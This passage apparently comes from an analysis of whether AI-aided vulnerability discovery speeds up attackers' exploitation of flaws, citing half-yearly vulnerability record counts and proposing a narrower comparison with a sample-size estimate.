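In the second half of 2025, records grew by about 3 per cent and quick exploitation was probably steady, so both answers would have been no. In the first half of 2026, records grew by 44 per cent and quick exploitation by roughly 3 per cent, which gives the second row. The attackers' share of new flaws fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 per cent. For the second half of 2026, the first answer is already yes, because Epoch counted more than 71,000 records by the end of November, over twice the previous half-year's total. The second answer depends on VulnCheck's data, which is not yet available.

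This pair of questions separates finding flaws from attacking with them, but doesn't isolate AI's effect from other causes. A narrower pair could partly do so. The first question would be how many of the flaws published in a given half-year trackers credit AI with finding. The second would be whether attackers use a larger share of those flaws within 180 days than of other flaws in the same products. Comparing flaws in the same products would account for people's tendency to point AI at important software.

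The second question would need a large sample. If attackers normally exploit 1 per cent of flaws, a group the size of Garrity's 1,061 should contain about 11 exploited ones, though the number would usually vary between 5 and 17 by chance. A sample that size could be enough to detect a doubling of the rate, but probably not a rise of a quarter.
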